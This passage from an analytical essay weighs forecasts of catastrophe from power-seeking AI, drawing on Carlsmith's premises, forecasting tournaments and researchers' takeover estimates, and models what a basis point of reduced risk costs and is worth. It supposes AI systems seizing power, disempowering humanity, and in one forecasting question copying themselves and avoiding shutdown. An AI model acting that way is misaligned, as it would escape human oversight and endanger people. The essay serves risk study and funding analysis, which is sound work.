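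A chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might deploy an unsafe system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes his result as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for these cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI helps a small group seize power.

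Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities of their own, with a median of about 3%. Open Philanthropy later paid for a group of superforecasters to consider the same premises, and they gave their final answers in May 2023. Here are their medians, with the answers of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
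| APS systems feasible | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

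The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about how soon APS systems would be feasible and how hard it would be to make them safe. Their overall probability of catastrophe was still lower than his, because they expected people to contain the damage and thought a permanent loss of human power would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that last judgement more a matter of ethics than of forecasting, and he changed his own estimates only a little towards theirs.

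Kokotajlo and the superforecasters both gave overall probabilities well above the product of the probabilities they gave for each premise. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain both gaps. Kokotajlo's could also come from routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. Some of the superforecasters' gap may arise because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't give exactly its median overall answer.

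### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. They refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the institute offered rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported these median forecasts for AI:

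| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates varied far more. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

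Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

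Four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

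The failure to agree also has more ordinary explanations, so it is weaker evidence than "four months of debate" suggests. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

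The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major risk, so some of the experts probably joined because they were already worried.

Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the distant future. The fifth who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. That is some evidence that the risk is lower, but the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

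Another result casts doubt on estimates of very small probabilities in general. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", the estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. But even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

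### What drives the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

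The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussions. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted demonstrations like this instead of theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced none. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top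 questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

The two groups also gave similar chances that AI would surpass humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the concerned group at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected society to respond better and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI.

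The two groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. A funder who cares about the distant future may therefore find less disagreement than the estimates for 2100 suggest, although forecasts over a thousand years deserve little confidence.

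In making their forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

One commenter on the study argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade forecasters with good records is strong evidence against it. Another noted that the concerned group described its own view as "non-extinction requires many things to go right". Each side can therefore accuse the other of relying on a long chain of events. A general distrust of long arguments can't settle the dispute, because people first have to agree on whether survival or disaster is the default.

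### Individual estimates and what they measure

Many more people heard about such estimates in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement.

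Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes "10%" from someone in Hubinger's position as an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including a very low one. But leaving out the number wouldn't remove the judgement behind it. Carlsmith gives numbers because people can understand "significant risk" very differently, which makes disagreements harder to find.

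Estimates of catastrophe may refer to different events. In an online discussion in 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at around 35%. This is far higher than Hubinger's estimate, but it includes takeovers that don't kill everyone. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with his colleague Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying these numbers gives about a 9% chance of extinction, slightly below Hubinger's figure. The comparison is still imperfect, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover.

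Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people then alive, on average. Combined with Shlegeris's 35%, this gives each person alive today roughly a 17% chance of dying from a takeover. The same view of the future can therefore produce a headline figure of 35%, 17% or 9%.

Humanity could be permanently disempowered without going extinct. People could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control without any sudden takeover, and they might still live comfortably afterwards. A common argument for low extinction estimates in the Persuasion Tournament was that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. That argument doesn't lower Carlsmith's estimate, which includes disempowerment, because a few thousand survivors would have no power over humanity's future. The 5% median among AI researchers and the 25% median among safety leaders also combine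 extinction with disempowerment.

### What a risk estimate assumes about safety work

Forecasters also have to guess how much safety work other people will do. Let *R*(*x*) be the probability of catastrophe if the world spends *x* on safety from now on, and let *m* be the amount the forecaster expects. The published estimate is then roughly *R*(*m*), while the benefit of a small extra sum *d* is

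$$R(m)-R(m+d).$$

A forecaster's estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't determine how much they think more safety funding would lower it. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk would be 40% without further safety work, and expects such work to bring it down to 5%. Another thinks the risk is 5% however much anyone spends. Both would report 5%, but only the first has any reason to fund safety work. A third, who thinks the problem is too hard to solve in time, might report 60% and still see no benefit in spending more.

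Even the first forecaster may not value an extra dollar highly, because the fall from 40% to 5% is a total effect, not the effect of one more dollar. As Hadshar and the institute put it, if AI risk is completely intractable, it doesn't matter whether the risk is high or low. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence suggests that important work remains, but a donor can't infer from it whether more money would produce a plan.

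Low estimates can depend on safety work just as much. Some of the tournament's forecasters gave lower risks because they expected the field of AI safety to keep growing, AI to help with safety research, and governments to regulate AI successfully. If a funder stopped paying for safety work because of these low estimates, it would undermine one of the assumptions behind them. If forecasters already expect a foundation to keep making grants, its planned spending is part of *m*. Subtracting the benefit of those grants from the published estimate would count it twice and make the remaining risk look too small.

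The tournament's participants considered more than the probability of extinction when allocating money. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. But at the end of the tournament, superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending on catastrophic risks, and they gave more to preventing nuclear catastrophe than to AI. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded at the time.

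## Models of how much risk extra money removes

Suppose the world needs to solve a single problem to make advanced AI safe, and solving it takes *D* dollars of work. Other people will spend *m* dollars on it in time. A donor who adds *d* dollars changes the outcome only if *D* lies between *m* and *m* + *d*. If *D* is lower, the others solve the problem without the donor, and if it is higher, the donation isn't enough. Nobody knows *D*, so the value of the donation depends on the chance that *D* falls in this narrow range.

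### Where the outcome is in the balance

The same reasoning applies to everything the world might spend. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that advanced AI turns out safe however little people spend on safety, and a 15% chance that it ends in catastrophe however much they spend. In the remaining 25%, the outcome depends on how much they spend, and the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe under planned spending at 40%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 25%.

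No amount of money can bring this risk below 15%. If a new programme cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 39% in cases where effort matters, the overall risk falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

Researchers often choose projects by assuming that their work could make the difference. This is sensible, because if it couldn't, their choice wouldn't matter. But anyone who estimates what a project achieves per dollar has to multiply by the 25% chance that the assumption is true, or the estimate will be four times too high.

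The 25% also depends on what the money buys. If no amount of technical research could make a certain kind of AI safe in time, governments might still agree not to build it. Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, gave similar reasons for their own low estimates for AI safety projects. If the technical problems are very hard, money may not solve them, and if they are easy, someone will probably solve them without the extra money. If they are somewhere in between, someone still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solutions. The staff added that an outside billionaire might find it harder to get expertise and cooperation than an AI company or the US government.

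### Why each doubling might buy the same reduction

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked on how to set research priorities, proposed a way to estimate the chance of success when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he assumes that the difficulty is equally likely to fall in any doubling within some range. A problem is then as likely to need between $2 billion and $4 billion as between $20 billion and $40 billion. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches *z* is

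$$P(D\le z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Each doubling of total spending adds the same amount to this chance, so the returns are logarithmic.

For example, suppose the world has spent $1 billion without success and the problem could take up to about $1 trillion, which is ten doublings away. Each doubling then has a 10% chance of being the one that solves it. If a solution would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each doubling removes one percentage point of risk on average.

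A small donor pays for a tiny part of a doubling. If each doubling removes *g* of risk, an extra dollar on top of *z* removes

$$\frac{g}{z\ln 2}.$$

If *g* is one percentage point, adding $1 million to $1 billion of existing spending removes 14.4 microdooms, at a cost of $6.9 million per basis point. Adding it to $10 billion removes 1.4 microdooms, at $69 million per basis point. At this value of *g*, removing a basis point of risk always costs about 0.7% of the total already spent.

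This slightly overstates how fast the price rises. If spending $10 billion hasn't solved the problem, all the remaining probability is on costs above $10 billion. In the example, that raises the effect of the next $1 million from 1.4 to 2.2 microdooms. But the problem may be impossible to solve. Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the result by one's current probability that a solution exists, which should fall as failures accumulate.

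AI safety consists of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt shows that a whole field can also have logarithmic returns if its problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable to solve. If a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, solving the first ten takes $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, but each group brings roughly the same benefit. The order in which researchers tackle the problems makes surprisingly little difference. The argument fails if one problem matters far more than all the others, as controlling superintelligence might.

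Some evidence for the pattern comes from other fields. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially. But he also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors and found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If AI safety is still young enough for this to apply, ten times as much spending makes removing a basis point of risk only about three times as expensive.

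Logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know very little about a problem, and knowing more can justify a different one. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have produced one and delivered it to billions of people. Some plans for AI safety, such as building secure data centres or verifying an international agreement, may also have a minimum cost.

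The size of *g* is harder to establish than the shape of the curve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as its baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach 10%. The essay argues that most problems people can solve are easier than that. If so, and if a solution would remove ten percentage points of risk, *g* is at least 0.1 percentage points. This lower bound assumes that the problem can be solved, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that.

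### The published estimates

Anna Salamon gave one of the first estimates at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the lives at stake at about 7 billion. One comment on a Singularity Institute (2011) fundraising appeal quotes her conclusion as "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives", or eight lives per dollar. Another comment on the appeal converts this to a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction per dollar. At eight lives per dollar, lowering the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost about $90,000.

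Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She also said the bargain seemed robust, and might be ten times worse if AI developed more gradually. Years later she said her estimate was lower, though still high, and that she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust. Readers also disagreed about whether the figure applied to donations to the Singularity Institute or to work on the problem in general.

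Nikola Jurkovic estimated in 2023 how many microdooms one more person working on AI safety would prevent. He used three models, which he called extremely naive:

- In the first, returns are logarithmic and a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk. Adding one person to the 350 then in the field removes 49 microdooms.
- In the second, those 350 people already remove ten percentage points between them, with a tenth of them responsible for most of it. The mean is 286 microdooms per person and the median 31.
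- In the third, growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes ten percentage points at a steady rate, which gives 10 microdooms per person.

If a career lasts ten years and costs $500,000 a year including overheads, or $5 million in total, the three models imply prices of about $10 million, $1.7 million (using the mean) and $50 million per basis point. The real cost could be higher because money doesn't easily buy good researchers. In one survey, organisations in the effective altruism movement said they would give up about $4 million in donations on average to get a senior employee three years earlier. At that rate, a ten-year career costs about $13 million, and the three prices are about 2.7 times as high. The field has also grown, and with 2,000 people instead of 350, the logarithmic model gives about 9 microdooms for the next person.

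Rethink Priorities' calculator for comparing causes includes, by default, an AI safety "megaproject" that costs between $8 billion and $20 billion and has a 97.3% chance of making no difference. A reader who reworked the numbers found that the project would reduce existential risk over the next century by an average of about 0.6 percentage points, at a cost of $130 million to $330 million per basis point. Another reader noted that this left out the chance of making things worse. By default, if the project has any effect, there is a 30% chance that it does harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit of a success. If the 0.6 points counted every effect as good, correcting for harm multiplies the reduction by 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.61, and raises the cost per basis point to between $220 million and $550 million.

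Laura Duffy (2023), also of Rethink Priorities, defined twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk of any kind. In the nine she considered at least possible, the project removes 0.15 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion on average, so a basis point costs from $140 million to nearly $7 billion. In the other three, a basis point costs between about $2 million and $18 million, a range that includes several of Jurkovic's results. Duffy called these three scenarios implausible because they go beyond even optimistic researchers' estimates. She also cites an estimate by Eli Lifland that work on global catastrophes saves a life for $125 to $1,250. One basis point of 8 billion lives is 800,000, so this equals $100 million to $1 billion per basis point if all the benefit comes from preventing extinction.

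The highest cost estimates cover other risks as well as AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. According to *The price is right*, they estimate that spending $32 billion a year would raise the chance of getting through the decade by 0.5 percentage points. That is $320 billion over ten years, or $6.4 billion per basis point.

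In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra estimated that research to speed up the response to new pathogens would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved, which implies $20 billion per basis point of risk removed. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend very large sums on protecting the long-term future, so Cotra looked for something that could absorb the money and made a deliberately conservative estimate. She thought that work on AI was more cost-effective, so the $20 billion figure is not her estimate for AI safety.

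| Estimate | What the money pays for | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | Early work on AI risk | $90,000 |
| Jurkovic, at $5 million per career | One more person in AI safety | $1.7 million to $50 million |
| Rethink Priorities | AI safety megaproject | $130 million to $330 million |
| Lifland | Preventing global catastrophes | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Duffy, nine possible scenarios | Reducing existential risk | $140 million to $7 billion |
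| Shulman and Thornley | Government action on several risks | $6.4 billion |
| Cotra | Faster responses to pathogens | $20 billion |

### Why they differ by a factor of 200,000

Two inputs can produce most of this range: how much the world has already spent, and how much risk each doubling removes. With logarithmic returns, they give these prices per basis point:

| Spent so far | 0.1 points per doubling | 1 point per doubling | 5 points per doubling |
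|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $690,000 | $69,000 | $14,000 |
| $1 billion | $69 million | $6.9 million | $1.4 million |
| $10 billion | $690 million | $69 million | $14 million |
| $100 billion | $6.9 billion | $690 million | $140 million |

Salamon's $90,000 looks less strange beside the first row, since very few people were working on AI risk in 2009. But defending her estimate this way, with one percentage point per doubling, means believing that the field removed over six percentage points of risk as it went from $10 million to $1 billion, which takes more than six doublings.

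The megaproject is an expensive way to reduce risk partly because it is so large. Adding $8 billion to $20 billion to an existing $1 billion would be between three and four and a half doublings. If each doubling removed one percentage point of risk, each basis point removed would cost $25 million to $46 million on average. Rethink Priorities' settings are therefore equivalent to only 0.14 to 0.19 percentage points per doubling, which fits its staff's doubts about what money can achieve.

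The right row for a donor depends on how much the world will have spent by the time it needs the results, because others would later have done much of the work that a donor pays for today. One commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* guesses that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but that the world will probably spend tens of billions over the next few decades. The commenter thinks returns at that margin are 10 to 100 times lower. If total spending reaches $10 billion before advanced AI arrives, the $69 million in the table is a better guide than the $6.9 million, even for someone who donates today.

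Even one person's estimates can differ by a factor of 4,000. One writer made a cautious estimate and a central estimate of the value of an hour's work on AI safety. In the cautious version, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In the central version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points. At $500,000 per researcher per year, lowering the expected risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $100 billion in the first case and $25 million in the second.

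### Guesses and shared mistakes

These inputs are guesses. No data supports the 97.3% chance of no effect, and Rethink Priorities itself warned that its default assumptions "should be taken lightly". In medicine, researchers can observe how much life expectancy rises as research spending grows and use that to set the scale of a logarithmic curve. They can't do this for AI safety because they can't observe the risk.

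Evaluators can instead measure what a project produces. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests counting outputs such as research papers, insights, policy engagement and mentoring, adjusted for quality. This works well for comparing similar projects, but to compare a paper with a meeting in a ministry, evaluators still have to guess how much each is worth.

Very favourable estimates deserve the most suspicion, even if they come from honest people. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life. Within a few years GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated the figure at $1,600 for a charity that gives out malaria nets, and its estimate for its best charities is now around $5,000. The figure rose 25-fold even though researchers in this field can run trials and count deaths.

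Karnofsky argued in 2011 that a donor should combine any such estimate with what they already know about how much charities usually achieve. Suppose the true effectiveness of projects typically varies by a factor of 10^*τ* around the average, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10^*σ*. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the donor should keep only a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

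of the claimed number of powers of ten. With *τ* = 1 and *σ* = 2, the fraction is a fifth. A project that looks 10,000 times as good as average is then probably about six times as good.

Rough estimates still have some value, and the correction itself depends on a guess about *τ*, which measures how much projects really differ. If they differ as much as estimates err, so that *τ* is also 2, the same project is probably 100 times as good as average. People who think that preventing extinction does far more good than ordinary charity will choose a large *τ*, and those who think that doing good is hard everywhere will choose a small one. Karnofsky himself doubted that anyone could make this adjustment well with an explicit formula.

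A subtler mistake is to multiply the averages of inputs that depend on each other. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 50% and an extra $1 billion removes 0.1% of that risk. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and the $1 billion removes 5% of it. The reduction is 0.05 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or 0.075 on average. Multiplying the average risk of 26% by the average share removed, 2.55%, gives 0.66 percentage points, nearly nine times the correct figure. Multiplying within each case before averaging avoids this error.

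Errors can also spread from one estimate to another. When members of the effective altruism movement discussed in 2021 how much to pay to reduce risk by a basis point, several independently suggested between $100 million and $1 billion. But one of them had worked backwards from a project that people had recently become willing to fund, and a friend had divided the movement's money by the remaining risk. Another assumed that grants to protect the long-term future were 10 to 100 times as good as grants for global health, derived a price of $34 million to $340 million, and pointed out that this was the wrong way to answer the question. Their agreement roughly reflects how much money the movement had and was willing to spend, and is very little evidence of how much a dollar achieves. The person who started the discussion later worried that others would base large decisions on such fragile numbers.

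### Money that replaces other money

All these prices assume that a donation adds to total spending, but it may only free up a foundation's money for something else. Cotra explains in her interview that a foundation that plans to give away all its money should fund whatever beats its "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant it expects to make. So if a donor pays for a project the foundation would have funded anyway, the donor's true effect is to add a grant about as valuable as that last one, however good the original project was.

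Suppose a project removes 14.4 microdooms for $1 million, the foundation's last $1 million would remove 1.4, and there is an 80% chance that the foundation would have funded the project. The expected effect of the donation is

$$0.2\times14.4+0.8\times1.4=4.0\text{ microdooms}.$$

This is a reason to look for projects that large funders have overlooked or can't support, though a foundation may have rejected a project because it was bad. An early grant may also attract money rather than displace it, if its results persuade a government or a larger foundation to pay for more. In that case, $1 million adds more than $1 million to total spending.

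### Work that raises the risk

Safety research can also make AI more useful. A method that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes that system easier to sell, and the revenue pays for a more powerful one. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. A project that removes 14.4 microdooms then does more harm than good if it makes advanced AI arrive more than about 13 hours sooner.

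Thirteen hours is a large speed-up for $1 million. If developers spend $100 billion a year on making AI more capable, another $1 million of ordinary work would bring it forward by about five minutes. To reach thirteen hours, the safety project would have to speed up AI more than a hundred times as much as the same amount of ordinary spending. Most projects surely don't, though a technique that every company adopts might. If companies would have developed the technique themselves within a few months, both its benefit and its harm are smaller. The same arithmetic favours work that delays dangerous AI, because a $1 million project would match the 14.4 microdooms if it delayed AI by only half a day.

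Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question safety work more broadly in *AI Safety*. They argue that if a system is going to fail eventually, measures that keep it working longer may let it become more powerful first, so that the failure does more damage. Their argument depends on failure being inevitable. If people can prevent the failure, delaying it gives them time to do so. Developers may also learn from small early failures, but only if they respond to them.

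Duffy's scenarios show how much the chance of harm matters. Two of them differ only in the chance that a project does good if it has any effect, which is 90% in one and 55% in the other. Spending removes 1.6 basis points of risk per $1 billion in the first and 0.8 in the second. Duffy never lets the harm from a harmful project exceed the benefit of a successful one, so extra money lowers risk on average in all twelve scenarios. At 55%, it would raise risk on average if harmful projects did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as successful ones did good.

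Some donors also care more about avoiding harm than about an equal chance of doing good. When Duffy added a slight aversion to wasting money or making the world worse, every scenario with a 45% chance of backfiring became worse than doing nothing, but most of those with a 10% chance were still worth funding.

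## What lower risk is worth, and how much to spend

Whether to pay for a one-basis-point reduction in risk depends on what the reduction is worth, as well as on whether it costs $70 million or $7 billion. Governments have a standard way to price small reductions in the risk of death, and the economist Charles Jones has applied it to AI.

### Pricing a small risk of death

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain.

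*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million figure. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, people could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

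Jones compares this with Covid-19. Faced with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, but people who stayed at home were mainly protecting themselves from a danger they could see.

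Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 34,000 expected lives among 340 million Americans, worth $340 billion. Every published price for a basis point in the previous section is far below that, including the $20 billion for faster responses to pathogens. If those prices are roughly right, the US government should spend more on reducing risk, even if it counts only Americans alive today.

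Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion with deliberately cautious numbers. They assume that a decade of work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war costs $400 billion and lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by only 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Those lives are worth $646 billion at $7 million each, with a 7% annual discount because the benefit comes ten years later. With the 0.5-point reduction they consider more likely, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% annual discount, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

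### Jones's model

Jones also calculates the best amount to spend. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The person should keep adding to the second until another dollar does no more good there than it would as consumption. This gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v.$$

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side compares that spending with consumption. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by their yearly consumption. If the rest of a person's life is worth $10 million and they consume $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180.

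Jones's low case has a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning 1% more spending would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending 1.8% of income seems justified even if the spending is very ineffective.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, it arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. These are the results when one assumption changes at a time:

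| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

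The future generation is the same size as today's population, and each of its members counts for twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower, as in the sixth row, because less money then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions:

| Simulations | Average best spending | Share with zero | Share with at least 1% of GDP |
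|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Present people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The zeros come from simulations that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The 8.1% is an average of the amounts that would be best if a government knew which simulation was true. A government has to choose without knowing, so its best amount could be different.

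According to Gilson (2026), Jones still thought in January 2026 that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### A problem with the units

The percentages in these tables look much too high. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

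The cause seems to be that the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year. If both use the same unit, the first dollar in the baseline buys a reduction worth only 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the first table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. The low case shrinks too, because its 1.8% is a share of a single year's consumption, which comes to $1,000 a person in total, or $34 billion a year nationally over ten years.

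The corrected model still supports very large spending if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the usual median estimate among AI researchers, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. However, the researchers' estimate includes permanent disempowerment as well as death.

### The assumption that decides the answer

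Jones's baseline uses the very pessimistic assumption that spending a year's GDP, $31 trillion, would lower the risk by only 25 basis points, or over $1.2 trillion per basis point. That is about 155 times the $8 billion per basis point implied by Shulman and Thornley's figure of $400 billion for a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. This is why optimal spending in the corrected baseline is zero, even though removing a basis point of risk is worth $340 billion to Americans.

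Jones has no data on effectiveness and assumes a range of values, so the model can estimate how much to spend if spending lowers risk, but not whether it does. If returns are logarithmic, as in the previous section, the amount worth spending is proportional to effectiveness. If each doubling of total spending removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, the United States should keep spending until the total reaches about $4.9 trillion. At 0.01 points it should stop at $490 billion, and at 0.001 points at $49 billion.

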